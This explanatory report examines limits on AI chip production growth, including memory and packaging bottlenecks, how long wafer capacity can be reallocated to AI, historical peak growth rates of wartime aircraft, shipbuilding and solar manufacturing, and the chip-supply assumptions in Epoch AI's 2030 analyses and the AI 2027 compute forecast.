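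Each new chip also carries more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141 and a B300 has 288. Supplying as many B300s as H100s therefore takes 3.6 times as much HBM. This helps explain why the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, but only 83–86% in later quarters, after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. By then HBM was the scarcer part, and Epoch AI reports that the memory bottleneck will probably last through 2027.

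Packaging could still slow growth in 2026. The year-end figures imply that average CoWoS capacity over the year roughly doubled in 2025 and will rise about 1.6x in 2026. In 2025 the industry added 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2024 on twice the packaging capacity, a gain of about 1.3x per packaged wafer. The same gain in 2026 would limit growth to about 2.1x. Growth could be faster if designers use the spare capacity left at the end of 2025, or if Rubin chips deliver more computing power per packaged wafer than Blackwell did.

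### How long reallocation can last

Logic wafers still leave plenty of room for reallocation. Suppose AI chips use a share *s* of leading-edge wafers. Each year AI's wafer use grows by a factor *g* and the total supply by a smaller factor *w*. After *t* years, AI's share is *s* × (*g*/*w*)^*t*. Setting that equal to 100% and solving for *t* gives the time until AI uses every wafer:

**years = ln(1/s) / ln(g/w)**

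The table assumes a starting share of 11% and wafer supply growing 1.15x a year, which is close to SEMI's forecasts for advanced capacity. The last column shows when AI would use half of all wafers.

| Yearly growth in AI's wafer use | Years until AI uses every wafer | Years until AI uses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65x | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 2x | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.2x (the 2025 rate) | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The growth factor in the formula is for wafers, so using a growth rate for H100e would be a mistake. If computing power grows 2.5x a year and computing power per wafer grows 1.3x, AI's wafer use grows only 1.9x a year, and reallocation lasts about four and a half years. The result also depends heavily on how fast the fabs expand. If wafer output kept growing 1.5x a year, as it apparently did in 2025, AI could maintain its 2025 rate for about six years.

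Reallocating wafers to AI can raise its share from 11% to at most 100%, a ninefold increase in supply however long the shift takes. After that, AI's wafer use can grow no faster than total wafer output, whatever customers are willing to pay.

### Why the limit comes sooner

AI accelerators can't take every wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably uses more wafers from the 3 nm family than the four AI chip designers combined. Phone makers will pay a good deal for wafers to keep selling phones. AI data centres also can't use their accelerators without ordinary processors and networking chips, some of which are made with the same advanced processes. Half of all wafers is therefore a more plausible ceiling than all of them, though nobody knows the exact limit.

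The newest processes will also run short before the whole 3 nm and 5 nm category does. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but Rubin uses 3 nm, as do Google's TPU v7 and AMD's latest accelerators. The world produced about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers in 2025. If all 380,000 wafers used for AI that year had been 3 nm, they would have been 27% of that output. If 3 nm supply then grew 1.15x a year and AI's use doubled each year, AI would need every 3 nm wafer within two and a half years. This is a pessimistic case, because 3 nm output grew about 1.8x in 2025 and may keep growing faster than the total. But it shows why Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

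HBM is the first limit on AI chip output, because almost all of it already goes into AI chips. Until memory makers can produce much more, the logic wafer capacity still available for AI chips is of limited use. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

### The cost to other buyers

The growth in HBM, a specialised form of DRAM, has left makers of phones, cars and games consoles short of memory, because the same companies supply both. In December 2025 a Micron executive, whom Epoch AI quotes, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

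The shortage continued in 2026. In April Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would more than double over the year, and in May Epoch AI reported that all three major HBM suppliers had effectively sold out.

AI companies are paying more too. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If higher memory prices reduce sales of phones and PCs, some leading-edge logic wafers may become available for AI chips.

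## How fast have other industries grown at their peak?

The published figures show the world's wafer capacity growing by at most about 16% in a year. Other industries have grown much faster. American aircraft factories raised their output 45-fold in four years during the Second World War, and the solar panel industry, which was already large, raised its output more than fivefold between 2018 and 2023. The wartime rates depended on a government that could redirect the whole economy, and most of the other very high rates come from industries that were still small.

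### Aircraft and ships in the Second World War

American military aircraft output, measured by airframe weight, grew an average of 2.6x a year from 1940 to 1944. It rose from 24.6 million pounds to 1,101 million, including spare parts, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. Output grew 3.7x in 1941, 3.5x in 1942, 2.4x in 1943 and 1.5x in 1944, averaging 3.1x a year over the first three years. The number of planes grew only 16-fold, or 2x a year, but weight is a better measure of production because the average plane went from less than 3,500 pounds at the start of 1941 to almost 11,000 at the end of 1944.

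The factories grew more slowly than their output. Floor space increased perhaps twelvefold over the four years and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold, or about 1.9x and 2x a year. Most of the remaining growth came from better production methods. Monthly output per worker rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944), though longer hours explain part of the early gain. The growth in floor space is a closer precedent for forecasting fab construction than the growth in airframe weight.

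Shortages slowed the expansion for most of the war. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942. A new bomber plant in Omaha had half its tools in January 1942, when it should have had all of them. Aluminium was short until the summer of 1943, and experienced managers were hard to find throughout. But the growth ended because the government cut its orders. Factories delivered about 9,100 planes in March 1944, the peak month, and 6,585 that December, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest.

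Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster for a short time. The United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) measures shipbuilding output in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry. Deliveries rose from 0.64 million tons in 1940 to 1.16 million in 1941, 8.09 million in 1942 and 19.27 million in 1943. They grew 7x in 1942, the best year, and an average of 3.1x per year from 1940 to 1943.

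Much of this came from building each ship faster. The standard emergency cargo ship was the Liberty ship. The first two took about 35 weeks each to build, while the average in December 1943 was 39 days. The industry also gained yards and workers. The number of American shipyards that could build ocean-going vessels rose from 10 in 1937 to 40 by the end of 1941. Shipyard employment, which includes naval construction and repairs, grew about 1.9x a year, from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*.

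In 1944 deliveries fell by about 3 million deadweight tons. By then the Allies had replaced their shipping losses, and the yards were switching to faster cargo ships and military vessels, which carry less for their size. Output measured by the weight of the ships themselves rose in 1944.

### What the wartime rates depended on

Many of the factories used to make aircraft already existed. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government sharply cut civilian production, and car companies moved into aircraft. When employment in aircraft engine plants peaked, car companies employed half of the workers there. *The Production Record* estimates that subcontractors produced about 30% of all airframe weight, while Levenson estimates a fifth. This was reallocation, like TSMC moving wafers from phones to AI chips, except that the aircraft industry could draw on most of American manufacturing.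 Conversion could still be slow. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run started production later than most because car-factory methods were hard to adapt to airframes.

Manufacturers also had a guaranteed buyer, so they didn't have to worry about long-term demand. The aircraft programme cost almost $45 billion, about a quarter of all American spending on munitions. For merchant ships, the government paid for seven new emergency yards and raised its target for 1942 and 1943 from 12 million tons to almost 27 million within about six months, according to the Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943*.

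The main designs were ready or well under way. *The Production Record* lists twelve major combat planes, and work on all of them had begun before Pearl Harbor. The P-51 fighter took two years from the start of design to the 500th plane, and the B-17 bomber took nearly eight. Design of the P-51, the P-47 and the B-29 began in 1940, well before the years of highest output. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists these three among the planes designed and produced during the war, which is true if the war is dated from its start in Europe.

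Finally, the products were far easier to make than advanced chips. Assembly lines let aircraft makers hire large numbers of unskilled workers. Shipyards built Liberty ships to an almost completely standard design, from large prefabricated sections, and welded them instead of riveting them. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined records from Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that its gains in output per worker came with more capital per worker and a higher risk of serious fractures in the ships. Chipmakers have much less room to give up quality for output, because a die with badly printed circuits may not work at all. Carmakers could also learn to machine aircraft engines, whereas no other industry has machines that can print 3 nm circuits.

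These conditions make wartime production a weak precedent for commercial growth, whatever a similar effort might achieve for chips. The economist Alexander J. Field argues that the product mix and relative costs of 1942 to 1945 were unique to those years. He finds that American manufacturing was less productive in 1948 than in 1941, so the lessons of mass-producing bombers did not carry over well to ordinary goods.

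### Solar panels

Solar panels are a better test of how fast an industry can grow in peacetime. Their makers measure output by the power the panels can generate in full sunlight, in gigawatts (GW). The International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, IEA PVPS, has compiled production figures going back to 1993.

World photovoltaic output rose from 2.1 GW in 2006 to 36.6 GW in 2011, or 1.8x a year, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). It grew fastest in 2007 and 2010, at about 1.9x each year, then stayed flat in 2012. Subsidies are a likely reason. IEA PVPS describes booms in Spain, Italy and several other countries between 2008 and 2012 that strained public budgets, after which most of these markets took years to recover.

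A second boom began from a much larger base. Output rose from 179 GW in 2020 to 612 GW in 2023, an average of 1.5x a year, with 1.6x in the best year. Over the five years from 2018, growth averaged 1.4x a year. It fell to 1.2x in 2024 because companies had built too many factories. They had the capacity to make 1,405 GW of panels that year but made 726 GW. In December, a typical panel sold for 7.8 cents a watt, less than the roughly 9.5 cents a watt it cost to make.

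Solar panel manufacturing capacity grew by an average of 1.45x a year, from 219 GW a year in 2019 to 1,405 GW a year in 2024. Companies, most of them Chinese and privately financed, built factories faster than the market could absorb the panels. That overbuilding makes solar a useful precedent for fab construction.

Watts overstate the growth in physical production, much as H100-equivalents do for chips, because better cells produce more power from the same amount of material. Solar cells needed 5.6 grams of purified silicon per watt in 2015 and about 2 grams in 2024. Over that period, panel output in watts grew 1.3x a year, but silicon use grew only about 1.17x a year. Thinner wafers account for part of the saving, so wafer area grew faster than silicon use. Growth in a single year can be much faster. World production of purified silicon, nearly all of it for solar, grew 61% in 2023, to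 about 1.6 million tons.

Solar installations rose 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to PVTIME's *698GW New Installations! IEA PVPS 2025 Global Solar PV Market Report*. The 93% is well above the 62% growth in panel output in 2023, so it would be a misleading precedent for factory production. The trade body SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall in 2026, by 8% in its middle scenario, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity 2025 exceeds 3TW cumulative capacity*. The main cause is China, where the industry is trying to end a price war that has left many manufacturers unprofitable.

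Solar manufacturing is also smaller than the total solar market suggests. Solar installations were a $410 billion market in 2024, according to IEA PVPS, but at about 10 cents a watt the panels themselves were worth only some $70 billion. Chip sales in 2025 were more than ten times the value of those panels.

Lithium-ion batteries, smartphones and flat-panel displays also grew rapidly, and one of them may have grown faster than solar. Solar's rate can't be called the peacetime record without comparable production figures for these industries. Displays would be the most informative comparison with chips, because their makers also print fine circuits in clean rooms and the area of glass they process is a measure comparable to wafer area. Smartphones are a weaker match, since a phone factory mostly assembles parts that other companies make. Electric car sales, a rough guide to recent battery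 demand, rose 25% in 2024 to 17 million, but that is one year of a market already well past its start.

### Epoch AI's comparison from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI compared the growth of AI training compute (the FLOP used in a training run) with three earlier technological expansions to show how unusual that growth was.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
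| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2x | Phones in use |
| Solar capacity installation | 2001–2010 | 1.5x | Panels put into service |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3x | Genomes read |
| AI training compute | Recent trend | 4x | Operations in a training run |

None of the four growth rates directly measures factory output. Solar comes closest, and the IEA PVPS production figures give a similar rate, 1.6x a year from 2001 to 2010. Those figures leave out China before 2006, which may make growth look a little faster than it was. Phone production presumably also grew about 2x a year in the 1980s, but it started from almost nothing. Genome sequencing is a service, and laboratories could read far more genomes because each new generation of machines was faster and cheaper to run, so 3.3x growth in sequencing does not imply anything close to 3.3x growth in the number of machines.

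Growth in training compute reflects manufacturing growth even less. By Epoch AI's estimates, training runs have become about 1.2x longer each year and chips about 1.6x faster. That leaves roughly 2x annual growth in the number of chips per run, if developers use the chips equally well. A developer can double the number of chips in one run without anyone making more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, equal to about 2% of the H100 and H200 chips that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of that year alone.

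Training compute also grew fastest from a small base. Compute for the largest training runs grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to 2024, but only about 4.2x a year after 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, and that growth slowed once developers needed large dedicated clusters. Compute for notable language models grew even faster, 9.5x a year from 2017. For the largest of them, growth slowed to about 5x a year in 2020, once they had caught up with the biggest models of other kinds.

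The comparison shows that training compute has grown unusually fast, as Epoch AI intended. It can't show how fast factories can expand, and the 4x figure is not a growth rate for chip production.

### Why small industries grow faster

A company that has one factory and builds two more has tripled in size. An industry with 300 factories would have to build 600 more to grow at the same rate. Suppose the makers of factory equipment can equip 60 new factories a year. That limit wouldn't affect the small company, but the industry could grow by only 20%.

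Liberty ships are an extreme example. American yards delivered two in 1941 and 542 in 1942, a 271-fold increase. In 1943 they delivered 1,232, only 2.3 times as many as in 1942, although annual deliveries rose by more ships than the year before (690 compared with 540).

As an industry grows, it also starts to use up the supply of its inputs. In January 1942 Robert Lovett of the War Department warned that the new aircraft targets would take more than 80% of the country's aluminium. Solar cells used 17% of the world's silver in 2024, and their makers were looking for ways to use less. AI chips likewise already take about 90% of high-bandwidth memory.

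The solar figures show how the record falls as the industry grows. Each row of this table includes only periods that began with at least the stated annual output:

| Output at the start | Best single year | Best average over three years | Best average over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 GW | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| At least 10 GW | 1.9x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| At least 100 GW | 1.6x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
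| At least 500 GW | 1.2x | – | – |

The last row is based on a single year, 2024, when the factories could have made almost twice as many panels as they did. The industry's size had little to do with that slowdown, unless larger industries are more likely to outgrow their markets.

A large industry can still grow very fast when a government is buying. The American aircraft industry employed a million people by July 1942, and by Levenson's figures its monthly output rose 2.4x over the following year, from 27.4 million to 65.5 million pounds. It rose 1.4x the year after.

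### The highest sustained rates

| Quantity | Period | Starting size | Best single year | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merchant ships, deadweight tons | 1940–1943 | 0.64 million | 7.0x | 3.1x | United States Maritime Commission |
| US airframe weight | 1940–1944 | 24.6 million lb | 3.7x | 2.6x | *The Production Record* |
| US airframe weight | 1941–1944 | 90.5 million lb | 3.5x | 2.3x | *The Production Record* |
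| Solar panel output | 2006–2011 | 2.1 GW | 1.9x | 1.8x | IEA PVPS |
| Solar panel output | 2018–2023 | 116 GW | 1.6x | 1.4x | IEA PVPS |
| Solar factory capacity | 2019–2024 | 219 GW a year | 1.5x | 1.45x | IEA PVPS |

Solar factories expanded 1.45x a year for five years, the highest sustained rate in these figures for a large, capital-intensive industry in peacetime. World wafer capacity has grown about 1.12x a year over the same length of time.

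The best wartime comparison is American aircraft production, which grew 2.3x a year from 1941 to 1944. Starting in 1941 leaves out the first jump from a very small base. Airframe production, including subcontractors, already employed about 160,000 people at the beginning of that year and 360,000 at the end. Some of the growth came from large gains in output per worker, so the factories expanded more slowly than output.

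## What growth do Epoch AI's analyses assume, and why?

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI assumes that output of AI chip dies will grow 30% to 100% a year until 2030, while output of leading-edge wafers grows only 5% to 20%. The two assumptions are compatible because AI chips used such a small share of those wafers in 2024.

Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing 4x a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Electricity, chip supply, training data and communication delays between chips could each stop this growth, so Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with electricity the tightest limit and chip supply the next.

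A run of that size needs about 16 million H100e working for six months at 40% of their peak speed. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, that requires close to 100 million H100e worldwide. Epoch AI's median estimate is that a single developer alone could have 100 million H100e for one training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

### Where the 30–100% range comes from

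Epoch AI based the range on planned growth in CoWoS packaging and HBM, which were the scarcest inputs at the time. It then compared the range with demand forecasts from TSMC and AMD.

| Evidence in 2024 | What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent CoWoS expansions | Wafers packaged | 30–100% |
| TSMC's plan for CoWoS through 2026 | Wafers packaged | 60% |
| SK Hynix's medium- to long-term projection | HBM demand, probably in dollars | 60% |
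| An analyst firm's forecast for 2023–2028 | HBM production volume | 45% |
| TSMC's five-year forecast | Demand for AI servers | 50% |
| AMD's forecast through 2027 | Demand for data-centre chips | 70% |

Epoch AI converted the demand forecasts from revenue into volume by allowing for price rises. TSMC's operating margin had been rising by about five percentage points a year, so Epoch AI lowered TSMC's growth forecast from 50% to about 35%, and AMD's from 70% to about 60%. Its stated formula subtracts the rise in margin from revenue growth, which would give 45% and 65%.

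The lower figure for TSMC is closer to the result of a fuller calculation. A chip's price is the cost of making it divided by (1 − margin), so if that cost stays the same, a margin that rises from, say, 45% to 50% raises the price by 10%. Revenue growth of 1.5x then means volume growth of 1.5/1.1, or 1.36x, and AMD's 1.7x becomes 1.55x.

All these figures fall within the 30–100% range, but TSMC's packaging plan is better evidence of supply than AMD's forecast. TSMC intended to build the capacity itself, while AMD was forecasting customer demand and depends on TSMC to make its chips. The HBM figures for 2024 are a poor guide to later years, because Epoch AI expected HBM volume to double or triple that year largely as a result of memory makers moving capacity from ordinary DRAM.

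### From dies to 100 million H100e

Epoch AI also assumes that new chips become 44% faster each year, so the computing power produced grows between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. Its model adds each year's output to the existing stock. In the model, one developer gets between 10% and 40% of that stock and uses about 80% of its share for training.

A simplified calculation comes close to Epoch AI's median. Suppose the industry makes 2 million H100s in 2024, the high end of expectations at the time, and die output then grows 60% a year. If chips also get 44% faster each year, output in H100e grows 2.3x a year and reaches about 300 million in 2030. Total output from 2024 to 2030 is about 530 million H100e. A developer that owns a quarter of this and uses 80% of its share for training would have about 105 million H100e for training.

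The same developer has about 37 million H100e with die growth of 30% and about 350 million with 100%, so uncertainty about this one growth rate is enough to produce most of Epoch AI's range. A one-year delay would also cut the total of 530 million H100e by more than half, because more than half of them come from 2030 alone.

The calculation may also count some silicon twice. Epoch AI's growth rate is for dies of a fixed size, and Epoch AI notes that the number of finished chips may grow more slowly because newer chips contain several dies. But chips with more dies are also faster, and the 44% may include some of that gain. In 2025, computing power per unit of silicon rose only about 1.3x. Using 1.3x instead of 1.44x lowers the developer's 105 million H100e to about 62 million.

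### Are there enough wafers?

Epoch AI estimated that TSMC was making about 2.2 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers a year in early 2024, and that each wafer yields 28 H100 dies. At that yield, two million H100s would use about 71,000 wafers, or 3% of annual output. The table extends this calculation to 2030, with wafer supply growing 12% a year, near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly growth in dies | Dies in 2030 | Wafers needed in 2030 | Share of 2030 supply |
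|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 million | 0.3 million | 8% |
| 60% | 34 million | 1.2 million | 28% |
| 100% | 128 million | 4.6 million | 105% |

At 60% growth, AI chips use about 14% of all the wafers made from 2024 to 2030. Epoch AI expects their share to be around 20%, based on projections from TSMC and others, which would allow somewhat faster growth. At 100% growth, AI chips would need more wafers in 2030 than the fabs produce. Epoch AI's model caps die output at the total supply of advanced wafers, but the company found that this cap had no significant effect by 2030. The cap would matter only near the top of the growth range.

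But those shares are probably too low, because they start from H100s alone. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips from the four largest US designers used about 180,000 of the 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024. If that use grew 60% a year and supply grew 12%, AI would take about 60% of leading-edge wafers in 2030. Wafer supply would then be a serious limit even in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

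### From capital spending to wafers

From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's wafer capacity grew 8% a year and its capital expenditure (capex) 15%. Epoch AI asked what would happen if TSMC raised its capex growth to 50% a year, to match its forecast for AI servers, and scaled wafer growth up in proportion:

**8% ÷ 15% × 50% ≈ 27% a year**

Epoch AI justifies this by treating production as proportional to capex raised to some power. But a power law applies to growth factors, and scaling the percentages is only an approximation that works well when growth is slow. The exponent that fits TSMC's history is

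**ln(1.08) / ln(1.15) ≈ 0.55**

If capex grows 1.5x a year, wafer production then grows 1.5^0.55, or 1.25x, so the correct figure under Epoch AI's own assumption is 25%, not 27%. For capex growth between 30% and 70%, Epoch AI's method gives wafer growth of 16% to 37%, and the power law gives 16% to 34%.

The arithmetic error is small, but the assumption behind it has a larger problem. The power law ties capex to total capacity, even though capex pays for additions to capacity. TSMC could process 16.5 million wafers in 2023, so 25% growth would mean adding about 4 million in a year. It had added only 8.3 million over the previous nine years.

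New capacity is also becoming more expensive. TSMC's capex grew faster than its capacity, which suggests that the cost of adding a wafer of capacity rose about 6.5% a year. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) estimates that a chip plant cost $7 billion in 2017 and $20 billion in 2023, an increase of 19% a year. Plants may also have become larger, so the cost per wafer probably rose by less than 19% a year.

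Significantly upgrading a fab takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

The next table shows average wafer growth over six years if capex growth jumps to 50% a year. In this scenario, capacity initially grows 8% a year, no old capacity closes, and additions keep growing 8% a year until the extra spending starts to take effect.

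| Rise in cost per added wafer | No delay | Two-year delay | Four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% a year | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| 19% a year | 13% | 10% | 9% |

Growth of 27% is too high as an average for the years to 2030. Even with no delay and the slower rise in costs, growth doesn't reach 27% until the sixth year. It could go higher still if TSMC kept raising its capex 50% a year for longer.

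Epoch AI chose a growth range of 5% to 20% for leading-edge wafers instead of using the 27% directly. The range covers every result in the table and SEMI's forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow 14% a year to 2028. One remaining weakness is that Epoch AI derived the range from TSMC's total capacity, which can grow more slowly than leading-edge capacity.

The spending would also become very large. TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* If that amount rose 50% a year, it would reach about $280 billion in 2030.

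### If AI got every wafer

Epoch AI also calculated an upper bound, which assumes that TSMC devotes all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips from 2024 to 2030 and that there is enough packaging and HBM for all of them. The largest training run would then be between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, four to ten times larger than in the main estimate.

Most of that gain comes from raising AI's share of wafers from 20% to 100%, which multiplies the supply by five. The fabs expand no faster than in the main estimate.

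Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, so one customer can buy most of a process's output, at least while the process is new. Epoch AI thought Nvidia might eventually outbid Apple and others for advanced wafers, but did not include this in its main estimate. The full upper bound can no longer be reached, because most of the leading-edge wafers made in 2024 and 2025 went into other products.

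### From feasible to likely

The 2024 study's median of 100 million H100e is an estimate of what chipmakers could supply if their expansion plans worked out and someone paid for the chips, not a prediction that any developer will own that many. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion. It thought it plausible that companies would spend that much, but did not try to settle whether they would.

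Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that current trends can feasibly continue until 2030 and that this is the most likely outcome. It expects the installed computing power of leading AI chips to keep growing 2.3x a year, and the compute of the largest training runs to grow 4–5x a year.

Better chips would supply part of that 2.3x growth. If chips get 1.4x to 1.6x faster each year, the number of installed chips needs to grow only about 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

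A single large system may contain fewer chips than the H100e figures suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, extrapolates to a leading system of 2 million chips in 2030. Together, those chips would match the speed of about 20 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each would be roughly ten times as fast as an H100.

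Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is running, so training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while. But *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, while the stock, at 2.3x a year, would grow only 64-fold in five years. One run would then take up about 39% of the world's AI computing power, unless runs get longer or use the chips more efficiently. In the 2024 study, even the largest developer had at most about 32% available for training.

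Epoch AI predicts continued growth mainly because the trend has lasted. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, and extrapolating the trend from 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. Developers were also building or planning the next generation of large clusters, and their revenue was growing fast enough that it might pay for later ones.

That is good evidence of demand until about 2028, but weaker evidence that chipmakers can meet it until 2030. *AI in 2030* lists chip supply among the most credible causes of a slowdown, but Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, responds to six arguments for a slowdown, none of them about chip manufacturing. Opinion within Epoch AI was also divided. The same month, two of its researchers predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing power.

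### When the leading labs run out of room

A few developers could expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so their growth could hide a limit on total production. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, examined this in May 2026 and estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4x a year, while the world's total had tripled in 2025.

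In You's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock and keep growing theirs 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Until then, they can grow 4x a year without any acceleration in chip production. This may still be difficult and expensive, because other customers have already reserved much of the capacity under long contracts.

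This is consistent with newer median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute at 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 18% of the 16 million H100e operating at the time, assuming installation takes three months. Adding the frontier labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38%, so the five leading labs have less room to expand than the two-company example suggests.

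The gap between the labs and the industry may be widening. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5x. If the two companies' computing power grew 4x a year and the world's stock grew 2.5x, their share would rise from 18% to 100% in a little over three and a half years, around mid-2029.

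Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI computing power, their computing power can't grow much faster than the total. Josh You argues that 4x annual growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, capex has to grow about 3.1x a year (4/1.3). In 2025, new computing power grew 2.7x while the largest cloud companies' capex grew 1.7x, which suggests a gain of about 1.6x per dollar. At that rate, capex would have to grow 2.5x a year.

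You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Growth of 2.5x to 3.1x a year would raise that to between $6 trillion and $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 5% to 9% of today's world output. He thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically, which Epoch AI explores separately in its GATE model.

Josh You does not predict this. He expects the leading labs to slow down, to take over most of the industry's computing power, or both. Computing power would keep growing even in a slowdown. If capex stayed flat at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add chips to the stock, and if computing power per dollar grew 1.3x a year, each year's purchases would provide 30% more computing power than the last.

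## What growth do scenarios of AGI in the late 2020s assume, and why?

The best-known scenario of AGI in the late 2020s assumes no unusual growth in the fabs that make logic wafers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) AI chip production grows about 1.65x a year through 2027, mainly because a larger share of TSMC's advanced wafers goes to AI chips, and then slows to about 1.25x a year. The explosive growth is in software, once AI systems take over AI research.

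In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe AI that surpasses human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They later added that they had thought 2027 was the most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published the scenario with several research supplements, including Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which covers chips.

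### The chip forecast behind the scenario

Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He split this growth of 2.25x a year into 1.35x from more computing power per unit of chip area and 1.65x from factories producing more chip area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (one H100 = 1) | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
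| Growth in chip area | | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output, H100e | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at year-end, H100e | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The 1.65x figure is growth in silicon area, and the number of finished chips would grow more slowly. Nvidia's Rubin, which Dean expected to be in wide use by 2027, has about 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100, so 2027's output of 25 million H100-sized units of silicon would make about 10 million Rubins. Measuring area also separates performance gains due to larger chips from those due to better silicon. Epoch AI's 2024 model may have counted some of these gains twice.

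Dean got the 1.35x by extending a historical trend from Epoch AI, and he checked it against Nvidia's plans. He projected that a Rubin would be six times as fast as an H100. Dividing by 2.4 to account for the extra silicon leaves a gain of 2.5x over three years, or about 1.35x a year. Epoch AI's wafer estimates imply a similar gain of about 1.3x for 2025.

Dean assumed that AI systems would help only a little with chip design in 2027. He raised the average computing power per unit of area that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mostly because of new chips specialised for running AI models. He expected the leading companies to use automated research mainly for other things.

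The chip forecast also depends on AI being commercially successful, even though Dean describes it as relatively independent of the rest of the scenario. In the scenario, total spending on AI data centres rises from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, and the leading AI company's annual revenue rises from $4 billion to $140 billion.

### Why packaging and memory set the pace

Dean thought CoWoS packaging and HBM would be the bottlenecks until 2027, so the 1.65x comes from his forecasts for those two.

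For both, he started from the suppliers' projections of 1.6x a year, which Epoch AI had also used. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, so Dean expected it to beat its plan and reach about 2x a year. He then divided by 1.2, which gives about 1.65x, because packaging was becoming harder. Newer designs stack dies, which can lower yields and force TSMC to change its production lines.

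Dean treated HBM the same way. Memory makers had reportedly expanded their HBM lines 2.5x in 2024. He again assumed 2x and divided by 1.2, since they were moving from stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16.

His two adjustments nearly cancel out, so his forecast is close to the suppliers' own 1.6x. But the adjustments rest on different kinds of evidence. His main reason for expecting TSMC to beat its plan is the 2.5x expansion of 2024, which started from a small base.

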